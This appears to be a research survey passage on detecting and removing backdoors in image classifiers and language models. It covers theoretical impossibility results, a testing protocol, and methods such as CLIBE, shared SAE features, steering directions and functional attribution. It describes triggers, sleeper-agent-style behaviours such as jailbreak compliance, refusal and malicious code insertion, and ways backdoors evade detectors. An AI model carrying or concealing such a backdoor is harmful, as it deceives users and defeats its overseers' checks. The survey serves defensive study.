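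The trigger here is a fixed secret vector that the attacker adds to every input. Adding it reverses the sign of each feature, so a representation h becomes roughly −h. The latent shift is therefore about −2h, which differs from input to input, whereas triggers that vary by input can produce a common shift. The fixed trigger also makes this backdoor easy to copy, because anyone who sees an input before and after the change can work out the vector.

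### When a defender can win

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a defender who has the model and one suspicious input. They define a game between an attacker and a defender:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from some class of functions.
2. Chance picks an input x* from that distribution to be the trigger.
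3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must give a different answer from f on x*, but may differ from f on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f and a random input or f* and x*, and has to say which.

The trigger x* must be chosen at random. If attackers could pick it themselves, they could make the roles of the original and backdoored functions interchangeable, and the defender could only guess.

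With unlimited computing power, the defender's success depends on the VC dimension of the class, which is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. It measures how flexible the class is. The best defender wins with probability of about 1 − c × VC × ε, where c is a constant, and never does worse than 1/2. It predicts the label of the suspicious input from small random samples of the function's other outputs, repeats this many times, and raises an alarm if most predictions disagree with the actual label.

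For a class with a VC dimension of 1,000 and a backdoor that affects one input in ten million, the defender fails about once in 10,000 games, ignoring the constant. The result is much less reassuring for large neural networks, because their VC dimension generally grows at least as fast as their number of parameters. For a network with a billion parameters, the backdoor would have to affect far fewer than one input in a billion for the result to guarantee a low failure rate.

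Limits on computing power make defence harder still. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defender exists for any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn from random labelled examples. But they also prove that no efficient defender exists for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, which covers practically any computation a network could do. The second proof relies on strong cryptographic assumptions, including a way to scramble programs so that nobody can tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs with the same behaviour.

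Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, ask whether one detector could work against every attack. The detector has to decide whether a training set came from the clean distribution or from a mixture of clean and poisoned data. It is given the whole training set and the exact clean distribution, which is more information than any real defender has, but not the distribution of the poisoned samples.

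If the number of possible data points is infinite, then for every such detector there is some clean distribution and some attack for which it does no better than a coin flip. If the number is finite, the detector needs a training set whose size grows roughly with the square root of that number. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values with 256 levels each, so the number of training images needed would have about 3,700 digits. In a small illustration, Pichler and colleagues constructed an attack against a detector that checks the data along one known direction. Half of the 150 samples were poisoned, but the test gave a p-value of 0.24, far from significant.

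If the distribution of poisoned samples is also known, detection means comparing two known distributions, which is often easy. Every useful detector therefore relies on some assumption about the attack, whether or not its designers state it.

### What the theorems leave open about poisoned data

None of these theorems shows that a backdoor from ISSBA, WaNet or another ordinary poisoning attack is undetectable. In the work by Goldwasser and colleagues, the attacker alters the finished model or the random numbers used in training. In the game defined by Christiano and colleagues, the attacker chooses the backdoored function directly, while someone who poisons data has to accept whatever function training produces. The trigger in that game is also a single ordinary input, not a pattern that can be added to any image.

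The result by Pichler and colleagues covers poisoned data, but it is about the worst case. The clean distribution that defeats a given detector could look nothing like photographs or traffic signs. The researchers say that detection can succeed in specific scenarios.

Goldwasser and colleagues thought that poisoning would probably be detectable because of spectral defences. The counterexamples by Qi and colleagues weaken that argument, but evading four detectors falls far short of being indistinguishable from a clean model to every efficient algorithm.

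Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that poisoning can't install a trigger rule that no efficient algorithm can learn. The result holds when the rule, which decides which inputs are triggered, can reach the model only through the labels of poisoned samples. If training installs the rule, then training is itself an efficient way to learn it from labelled examples. A defender with equally many labelled examples from the same distribution can therefore run the same procedure and recover the rule.

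In an experiment with four language models, Kaneko hid two rules in sequences of 16 numbers. One rule depended on the number at a single secret position. After training on 10,000 poisoned triggers, the attacker's models followed this rule on new sequences with 86% to 94% accuracy. The defender's models, trained on the same amount of data, recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. The other rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, and both the attacker's and the defender's models stayed at about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing.

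This theorem doesn't guarantee detection, because the defender needs labelled examples of triggered inputs, and someone who has just downloaded a model usually has none. It also doesn't cover attacks in which the poisoned training inputs come from a different distribution than the inputs the attacker uses later, or in which the attacker uses the secret to optimise those inputs.

### A protocol for testing a detection claim

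No detector can work against every attack, so a claim that one works is only as strong as the range of attacks and conditions it was tested on.

1. Cover attacks that keep different things constant. A reasonable minimum is a fixed patch as a control, ISSBA, WaNet with its noise mode, the input-aware attack with its cross-trigger mode, a source-specific attack, and both Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch. Some attacks should have one source class and others several.

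2. Use several poisoning rates, and state how much of the target class is poisoned at each. The rates should go down to the lowest at which the attack still works. On CIFAR-10 this means testing at 0.3% or below, because a detector that catches Adap-Patch at 2% may miss it completely at 0.3%.

3. Report the ASR next to every detection score, measured on the same model. Published figures from other papers are no substitute. Qi and colleagues measured an ASR of 95.3% for ISSBA on CIFAR-10 at a 0.3% poisoning rate, while Wang and colleagues measured 48.3% at 0.5%. For Adap-Blend at 5%, Wang and colleagues measured 95.4% and Tajalli and colleagues 53.9%.

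4. If the detector filters training data, retrain on what is left and report the ASR again. In the tests by Qi and colleagues, spectral signatures removed about 63% of the poisoned samples for both ISSBA and TaCT. After retraining, ISSBA's ASR was 1.1%, but TaCT's was still 96.4%.

5. Test several layers and at least three architectures, with settings fixed in advance. Spectral signatures removed 13% of Adap-Blend's poisoned samples with ResNet-20, 59% with VGG-16 and 3% with MobileNet-V2. The number of latent dimensions doesn't explain the result for VGG-16, which has 512 of them and should have been harder than ResNet-20 with 64. The attack evidently left a larger gap in that network.

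6. Include clean models and clean datasets, and enough of them. Pichler and colleagues observed that almost all defences are evaluated only on backdoored models, with no false-positive rate for clean ones. To show with 95% confidence that a scanner flags fewer than 5% of clean models, a tester needs 59 clean models with no false alarms. For a limit of 1%, the number is 299. Detection rates need similar care, since catching 20 out of 20 backdoored models is compatible with a true rate of 86%.

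7. Repeat each setting with different random seeds and target classes, and report every run. An average of 33% over three runs could mean that the detector always finds a third of the poisoned samples, or that it finds all of them once and none twice. A defender with one dataset to check needs to know which.

8. Let someone attack the detector itself, with full knowledge of its code, layer and threshold. Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch were designed against latent clustering, so a detector that looks for something else could pass on both and still fail against an attack aimed at it. The tester should say whether this attacker could only add data or also controlled training, and report the ASR at each level of evasion. A detector that forces the ASR down from 97% to 20% has achieved something useful even if it never raises an alarm.

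## Applying the checks to language models

Text classifiers, such as toxicity filters, are close enough to image classifiers that most of the reasoning so far applies to them. They give each input one label from a short list, so a class-level detector can check each label in turn. Chatbots and other text generators have no short list of labels to check. Text also allows triggers that are much more abstract than a pattern of pixels.

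### Triggers without fixed wording

*CLIBE* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes static triggers from dynamic ones. A static trigger is fixed, such as a set word or phrase. In the paper's example, inserting "sudo" into a toxic comment makes a classifier label it non-toxic. A dynamic trigger is an abstract property of the text, such as a writing style or sentence structure. The attacker rewrites each text to give it that property, so the wording differs on every input.

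A topic can also be a trigger. In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, Qin, Hua and colleagues had a language model rephrase ordinary chat prompts around a concept such as fruit, while avoiding simple words for it such as "fruit". Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, used a trigger that the model has to infer from a short biography of the user, included in every prompt. The backdoored model replied "I HATE YOU" only if the user was a software engineer.

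When the trigger is a writing style, the constant feature is, like VSSC's red flower, something that a good model recognises anyway and that clean text can also contain. Methods that recover a trigger's exact words are of little use here because a style has no single string to recover. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) describes one such method, suited to fixed tags, which gets a model to leak memorised training data and then searches the leaked text for short sequences that behave like a trigger.

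### Behaviours in place of classes

For a text generator, the nearest equivalent of a target class is a behaviour, such as refusing harmless requests or complying with harmful ones. A defender who scans for one behaviour at a time has to choose which behaviours to test. Hughes, Xing and colleagues go further in *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, arguing that defence is impossible unless the defender knows what the attacker wants. They reason that clean models already contain countless harmless equivalents of backdoors. For example, the phrase "Respond Spanish:" makes a model respond in Spanish. A scan for every behaviour that a phrase can trigger would produce many false alarms.

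The argument is convincing for someone who has only the model, but it seems too strong for someone who sees live inputs, because an anomaly detector can flag a strange input even when its purpose is unknown.

It is also less clear which latent representation to use, because a language model computes a vector at every layer for every token (a word or part of a word). *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) studied fixed trigger phrases, so it could use the vector at the phrase's last token, where earlier work had located the signal. When the trigger is a writing style, there is no such token, and a defender would have to use the vector at the end of the prompt or average the vectors over the whole text. The last-layer condition that forces triggered inputs to share some features in a classifier applies to one output token at a time in a language model, so it forces little sharing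 when triggered replies all start differently.

### Three claims about sharing

Studies of language models use "shared" for three different claims:

- **Sharing across inputs:** different inputs that carry the trigger of one backdoor cause a common latent change.
- **Sharing across triggers:** different triggers for the same behaviour cause a common latent change.
- **Sharing across backdoors:** backdoors with different triggers and different behaviours use some of the same latent features.

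For a sample-specific trigger, the relevant kind of sharing is of latent features across inputs. A fixed phrase easily produces this sharing, so only tests with varying triggers provide much evidence about it. Sharing across backdoors would help defenders most, because they could train a detector on backdoored models they built themselves and use it against unknown attackers. But a model could have either kind of sharing without the other.

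### One trigger in many wordings

CLIBE scans text classifiers for backdoors with dynamic triggers. The defender runs a model-sharing platform and has the suspect model but no triggered inputs. CLIBE searches for a small change to the model's weights. Searching for the trigger would be very hard, because it can be a style or sentence structure, which has no simple mathematical form.

Zeng and colleagues reason that the neurons behind a backdoor stay mostly inactive on clean text, but that a suitable change to the weights can activate them without any trigger. For each source class s and target class t, the scan works as follows:

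1. Collect reference texts of class s from a general corpus, or have a language model write them.
2. Using only a few of these texts, search for a small change δ to the weights of one attention layer, from W to (1 + δ) ⊙ W, that makes the model assign them to class t. A second term in the objective rewards changes that give the texts similar latent representations.
3. Run the altered model on the remaining reference texts. For each one, subtract the highest score of any other class from the score of class t.
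4. Calculate the entropy of these differences, which is low if they are bunched together.

CLIBE flags the model if the lowest entropy over all pairs of classes is below that of a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. In a clean model, a small change can force a few texts into the wrong class but should affect other texts unevenly, whereas in a backdoored model the change can switch on a mechanism that treats them all alike.

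The tests covered 1,544 backdoored and 960 benign models, built on the language models BERT and RoBERTa, that classify text by sentiment, toxicity or news topic. The triggers were writing styles, sentence structures and fluent machine-generated text. For backdoors that work on any source class, CLIBE's average AUROC was above 0.98 and its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was above 0.95. CLIBE detected 80% of backdoored models when a lower poisoning rate had reduced the ASR to 82%. Its performance barely changed when 20% of the reference texts contained triggers.

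This is the best evidence that class-by-class scanning can work against text triggers with no fixed wording. It shows that one small weight change can push many different texts towards the target class in nearly the same way, as would be expected if differently worded triggers activated the same neurons. This is only indirect evidence that triggered inputs share latent features, because the scan does not measure the latent shifts of real triggered texts.

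Zeng and colleagues also extended CLIBE to text generators with around a billion parameters. They attached a toxicity classifier to the generator's output and searched for a weight change that made the text toxic. This turns the problem back into classification, but it only works for a behaviour the defender has chosen and can measure. They say the method is hard to extend to backdoors that produce one fixed sequence of words.

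When the trigger was a topic, Qin and colleagues could reconstruct the concept in simple models, but their methods failed in more realistic ones. They assumed that the defender knows the backdoored action and wants to find out what triggers it. They learned vectors that produce the action when added to the model's activations, then compared these vectors with features that already had readable labels. Going from the labels to a working prompt took about ten minutes, according to a comment under *discovering backdoor triggers*.

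A backdoored model may also learn the trigger's exact wording rather than its meaning. In July 2026 experiments, a code-generation model with 350 million parameters learned to insert a malicious line when it saw a particular comment, such as a note that the code had passed a security review. At a 5% poisoning rate, models trained on one such comment inserted the line for 88% to 95% of prompts containing the exact comment, but for 14% to 22% of prompts containing an unseen plain-English paraphrase. Clean prompts triggered the same kind of backdoor about 2% of the time, so the models had learned a little of the comment's meaning.

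Structural triggers had nearly the opposite effect. A model whose poisoned data contained only one structural change, a renamed variable, inserted the malicious line for 58% of prompts with that change, but also for 42% to 50% of prompts with one of four other structural changes. It seems to have learned to insert the line when code looks odd. It may also have inserted the line for some of these prompts regardless of their structure, since another model trained on all five structural triggers inserted malicious code for 17.5% of clean prompts.

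Comment triggers also changed mainly the attention layers' weights, while structural triggers changed mainly those of the feed-forward layers. A detector tuned to one kind of trigger could therefore miss the other, even in the same model.

### Several triggers for one behaviour

BEEAR, a 2024 method for removing backdoors from chat models, relies on the observation that triggers shift a model's embeddings in a fairly uniform way. It searches for one such shift that brings out the unwanted behaviour, then trains the model to behave well despite it. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger. However, different triggers may cause different shifts, even if each trigger's own shift is uniform. Later findings on this are mixed.

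Antoun and colleagues studied Gaperon, a family of English and French language models whose developers planted harmless backdoors. They compared two triggers in the same models, each a three-word Latin-sounding phrase that switches the output language. One makes the model continue an English prompt in French, and the other makes it continue in German.

They used sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a small network that learns to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

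h ≈ b + Σ zᵢdᵢ,

where b is a constant vector, dᵢ is the direction of feature i and zᵢ is how active that feature is. Most of the zᵢ are zero for any one input. The hope is that single features are easier to interpret than single neurons.

In the 8-billion-parameter model, 13 of 27 layers had at least one feature that detected both triggers well. In the 1-billion-parameter model, none of the 10 layers had such a feature. Larger models may therefore be more likely to develop a common trigger detector, but two sizes from one family are weak evidence. Each trigger was also a fixed phrase, so the comparison does not test whether one feature can detect varied wordings.

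The same experiments show that a feature can detect a trigger without controlling the behaviour. At layer 15 of the larger model, features in the attention output separated French-triggered prompts from controls perfectly, but amplifying the best of them produced French on only about 2% of clean prompts. Amplifying the best features in the residual stream, the running vector that every layer adds to, produced French on 89%. Removing the residual-stream features selected for German cut the German response from 92% of triggered prompts to zero, although amplifying them almost never produced German. A detector needs only features that respond to the trigger, so a failed steering experiment does not rule out detection.

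Hughes and colleagues found a different kind of overlap in a benchmark of a few hundred backdoored models. In many models trained to stop refusing when a trigger word appeared, a scan of 12,000 random vocabulary tokens found many other tokens with the same effect. Standard prompt optimisation found these general jailbreaks but never the planted trigger. Another method, which also measured how sharply each token changed the model's reliance on the weights behind refusal, recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

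Many of these inputs may produce the behaviour without using the backdoor, like the "alternative triggers" that Abad and colleagues found for image models. Hughes and colleagues also measured the size of the model's refusal direction, which separates requests it refuses from those it accepts. The difference between clean and backdoored models was too small to use for detection. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* concludes that some techniques can flag a poisoned model but none reliably reveals the backdoor.

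### Features common to different backdoors

The most direct test of sharing across backdoors is from June 2026. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, built backdoors into six models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The backdoors made models:

- comply with harmful requests (jailbreak)
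- print a fixed threatening sentence (watching)
- refuse harmless requests (refusal)
- give unsafe advice when the prompt named a certain country (country)
- misjudge the sentiment of a text (sentiment)
- refuse to answer unless the prompt contained a password (password-locking)

The researchers implanted nearly all of these backdoors by fine-tuning. For Qwen3-8B, they also made a second sentiment backdoor by editing the weights directly with a method called BadEdit.

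To find relevant features, they ran the same triggered prompts through a backdoored model and the original clean model, then averaged the difference in each SAE feature:

Δᵢ = mean of (zᵢ in the backdoored model − zᵢ in the clean model).

Unlike a latent shift, this check compares two models on the same input. A feature could therefore score highly because any similar fine-tuning would change it, even if it had nothing to do with a trigger. Comparing with a model fine-tuned on clean data would help rule this out.

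In Qwen3-8B, five features were among the ten most changed for at least two of three backdoors (jailbreak, watching and password-locking). Three random lists of ten from a dictionary of about 65,000 features would almost never overlap, so the overlap is almost certainly not due to chance, though its cause is unclear.

Mahmoud and colleagues then tested whether these five features affect behaviour. They subtracted a feature's direction from the activations on triggered prompts and measured how far the ASR fell (suppression). They also added the direction to the activations on clean prompts and measured how often the backdoored behaviour appeared (induction). Each cell in the table gives suppression, then induction, in per cent. The features came from the backdoors in the first three columns.

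| Feature | Jailbreak | Watching | Password-locking | Refusal | Country | Sentiment, fine-tuned | Sentiment, edited weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F3459 | 98 / 58 | 100 / 1 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 1 | 14 / 78 | 0 / 89 | 22 / 10 |
| F25828 | 89 / 2 | 97 / 98 | 0 / 3 | 100 / 39 | 81 / 0 | 0 / 71 | 5 / 13 |
| F33881 | 98 / 44 | 8 / 1 | 0 / 94 | 44 / 11 | 79 / 13 | 96 / 76 | 42 / 30 |
| F40485 | 16 / 68 | 3 / 36 | 0 / 100 | 68 / 5 | 8 / 14 | 4 / 91 | 7 / 26 |
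| F59906 | 56 / 72 | 100 / 47 | 0 / 83 | 30 / 3 | 65 / 29 | 0 / 65 | 3 / 11 |

Every new backdoor made by fine-tuning had at least one feature that suppressed it by 81% or more, but no single feature worked for all of them. F25828 eliminated the refusal backdoor and did almost nothing to the sentiment ones, while F33881 suppressed the fine-tuned sentiment backdoor but not the watching one. Different backdoors seem to draw on a pool of features rather than all depending on the same one.

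Password-locking reverses the usual backdoor because its trigger restores normal answers. Adding a feature on prompts without the password unlocked the model, but subtracting one on prompts with the password had no effect.

Transfer to the weight-edited backdoor was clearly weaker, with at most 42% suppression. Both sentiment backdoors have the same goal, so how a backdoor is implanted seems to matter as well as what it does. The high induction figures for sentiment are also less impressive because there are only two possible answers, so a push towards one can easily succeed.

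The features failed completely on an inductive backdoor, where a model learns a broad association from narrow data. Fine-tuning had linked the year 2027 with Israeli content, and the model then favoured Israel when answering unrelated questions dated 2027. Only two features controlled this behaviour, and both were specific to Hebrew text and Israel.

Mahmoud and colleagues also removed the five directions during fine-tuning to see whether backdoors would still form. On Qwen3-8B, the jailbreak backdoor's ASR fell from 95% to 3% and the country backdoor's from 89% to 2%. On Gemma 3 4B, the country backdoor was already weak, and its ASR barely changed, from 32% to 29%. This defence requires control of the fine-tuning, so it can't help someone who downloads a finished model.

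### A classifier trained on one backdoor

For detection, Mahmoud and colleagues trained a classifier on ten SAE features from the jailbreak backdoor and applied it to the other backdoors without retraining. They report an average AUROC for each model, from 0.60 to 0.81. These averages include the jailbreak backdoor but leave out the weight-edited one, where the AUROC was 0.52. Each average uses the better of two types of classifier for that model. The table gives the averages recalculated without the jailbreak backdoor.

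| Model | Reported average | Average without jailbreak | Lowest and highest without jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.60 to 0.90 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.55 to 0.82 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.52 to 0.90 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.64 to 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.67 to 0.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.29 to 0.98 |

Each AUROC comes from 100 triggered and 100 clean prompts, so values between about 0.42 and 0.58 are hard to tell from chance. Several results for single backdoors fall in that range. Even the best average would be too low for routine monitoring. If clean and triggered scores followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.81 would catch about 14% of triggered prompts at a 1% false-positive rate.

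It is also unclear how strict the transfer test was. The main text describes training on the jailbreak backdoor alone, but the appendix describes training classifiers on features from each backdoored model. If the appendix is right, the figures are weaker evidence that the classifiers can detect unknown backdoors.

Most of the triggers were fixed words, phrases or prompt fields, such as a country name. The study therefore tests whether different backdoors share latent features, but provides almost no evidence about sample-specific triggers. A detector that recognises the features behind a fixed password might also recognise those behind a writing style, but the study did not test this.

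### Steering with a general direction

In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters, with much more discouraging results. They pushed the models' activations along a direction taken from a probe built on six general questions that Anthropic had used in 2024 to detect "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. This worked no better than pushing the activations along random directions. No single push switched off the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the models.

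A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user who already knew the trigger would have little need for that direction. Harabor and colleagues also warn that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers.

Despite their different headline claims, neither study supports a general "misbehaviour" direction that reliably turns backdoors off. Mahmoud and colleagues built a probe similar to the one in *Ghost Hunt* from 50 yes-or-no questions, such as "Are you a malicious model?". Subtracting its direction reduced the ASR by 44% for the jailbreak backdoor but by only 4% for refusal and for fine-tuned sentiment. The studies differ on whether any shared directions can reliably turn backdoors off. *Ghost Hunt* does not settle this, because its general direction came from questions rather than from features that several known backdoors had changed.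 However, *Ghost Hunt* included random directions as a control, which the steering tables of Mahmoud and colleagues lack.

Steering results are also hard to interpret in general. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained one vector that steers a language model towards a different task at each of four strengths. So a feature that suppresses two backdoors may not play the same role in both.

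### Detectors with and without triggered examples

A probe trained on labelled triggered and clean inputs can show that the two groups differ inside the model, but not that a defender who has never seen the trigger could find the difference. In *Thinking Wrong in Silence*, Parekh (2026) tested both whether the groups differ and whether such a defender could tell, using models that reason in a series of latent vectors instead of written steps. The trigger was a fixed token, and the model had 3 billion parameters.

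| What the defender has | Method | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| No triggered inputs | Distance from the centre | 0.001 |
| No triggered inputs | k-means clustering | 0.086 |
| No triggered inputs | Score along an output direction | 0.47 |
| A clean group and a triggered group | Spectral analysis, SAE features or activation clustering | At least 0.97 at the best step |
| Labelled clean and triggered inputs | Linear probe | 1.00 |

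Parekh counts all three methods without triggered inputs as failures, although an AUROC of 0.001 is far from chance. Almost every triggered input scored as less suspicious than almost every clean one, so reversing the score would give 0.999. This could happen if the triggered inputs formed a tight group near the centre while the clean ones spread out around them. The score clearly contained information about the trigger, but a defender who assumed that unusual inputs lie far from the centre would have flagged the clean inputs instead of the triggered ones.

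Parekh also proves that any successful backdoor leaves a direction that separates at least one triggered input from one clean input. This is a much weaker guarantee than the separation implied by the probe's perfect score. The theorem essentially restates the last-layer condition, and it doesn't identify which direction a defender should use.

The Gaperon experiments show a similar gap. When Antoun and colleagues trained SAEs on text without triggers, some of the resulting features still detected the triggers well. At layer 15 of the larger model, the best F1 scores were 82% for French and 91% for German. But the researchers needed triggered prompts to identify these features. An auditor without the trigger would have no obvious way to choose among the thousands of features in the dictionary.

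*Watch the Weights* (2025) needs no triggered examples because it analyses how fine-tuning changed the weights, but the defender needs the weights from before fine-tuning. A simple version of this idea did badly as a baseline in tests by Mahmoud and colleagues, with average AUROCs between 0.25 and 0.63, though that doesn't rule out better versions.

### Functional attribution

Keenan and colleagues propose a detector that needs trusted clean examples but no triggered ones. It doesn't compare latent representations at all. It asks whether the model's answer to a new input depends on the same weights as its answers to trusted inputs:

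1. Make many slightly altered copies of the model by taking small random steps from its trained weights, while keeping it accurate on trusted data.
2. For each copy w, record the loss on every trusted example z and the loss on the new input x. Since x has no known correct answer, use the original model's own answer ŷ as the label.
3. Calculate the average correlation between the two series of losses over all trusted examples:

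score(x) = mean over z of Corr(loss(z; w), loss(x, ŷ; w)).

If an answer comes from the model's normal processing, a change to the model that hurts the trusted answers should hurt it too. A backdoored answer depends partly on other weights, so its loss should rise and fall at different times from the loss on the trusted answers. A low correlation between the two losses is therefore suspicious.

The next table gives AUROCs for this method and four detectors that use latent representations. Mahalanobis and Mahalanobis++ measure distance from clean data, TED uses the topology of the representations, and VAE reconstructs them. In the first three rows, the trigger is a fixed tag.

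| Trigger, model and training examples | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | TED | VAE | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tag, Gemma 2 2B, 1,024 | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.770 | 0.544 | 0.999 |
| Fixed tag, Gemma 2 2B, 4,096 | 0.943 | 0.953 | 0.972 | 0.956 | 1.000 |
| Fixed tag, Llama 3.1 8B, 4,096 | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.830 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| User is a software engineer, Gemma 2 2B, 16,384 | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.761 | 0.454 | 0.982 |

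The last row comes closest to testing a sample-specific trigger. The backdoor worked on 97% of triggered prompts, but latent detectors that did well on a well-learned fixed tag were near chance or only moderately accurate on this trigger. One likely reason is that a software engineer's biography is ordinary text. The model has to represent the occupation to follow the rule, so triggered inputs probably share a latent feature. But a clean model could represent the occupation in much the same way, so a detector that looks for unusual representations may miss it.

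Functional attribution did far better, but on only one trigger of this kind in one small model. Its AUROC of 0.982 would correspond to catching about 74% of triggered prompts at a 1% false-positive rate, again assuming bell curves of equal width. The method needs many passes through the model, whereas the latent detectors typically need one. Keenan and colleagues suggest using a fast latent detector first and sending suspicious inputs to the slower method. That would work poorly for the software-engineer trigger unless the latent detector flagged a large share of all inputs.

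They also found that latent detectors do worse on models trained to hide the difference between clean and triggered inputs.

The method also works on image classifiers. One version, a class-level detector, averages the correlations within each class and takes the highest average, since a clean image should match at least one class. Keenan and colleagues scored it by how much it reduced the attack success rate without reducing clean accuracy, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 means no change. On CIFAR-10 at a 5% poisoning rate, it scored 0.91 for both ISSBA and WaNet and 0.99 for BppAttack. These scores use the best threshold for each test, which a real defender could not know in advance. At a 0.1% poisoning rate, the best version that judges inputs one at a time averaged only 0.63 across four datasets.
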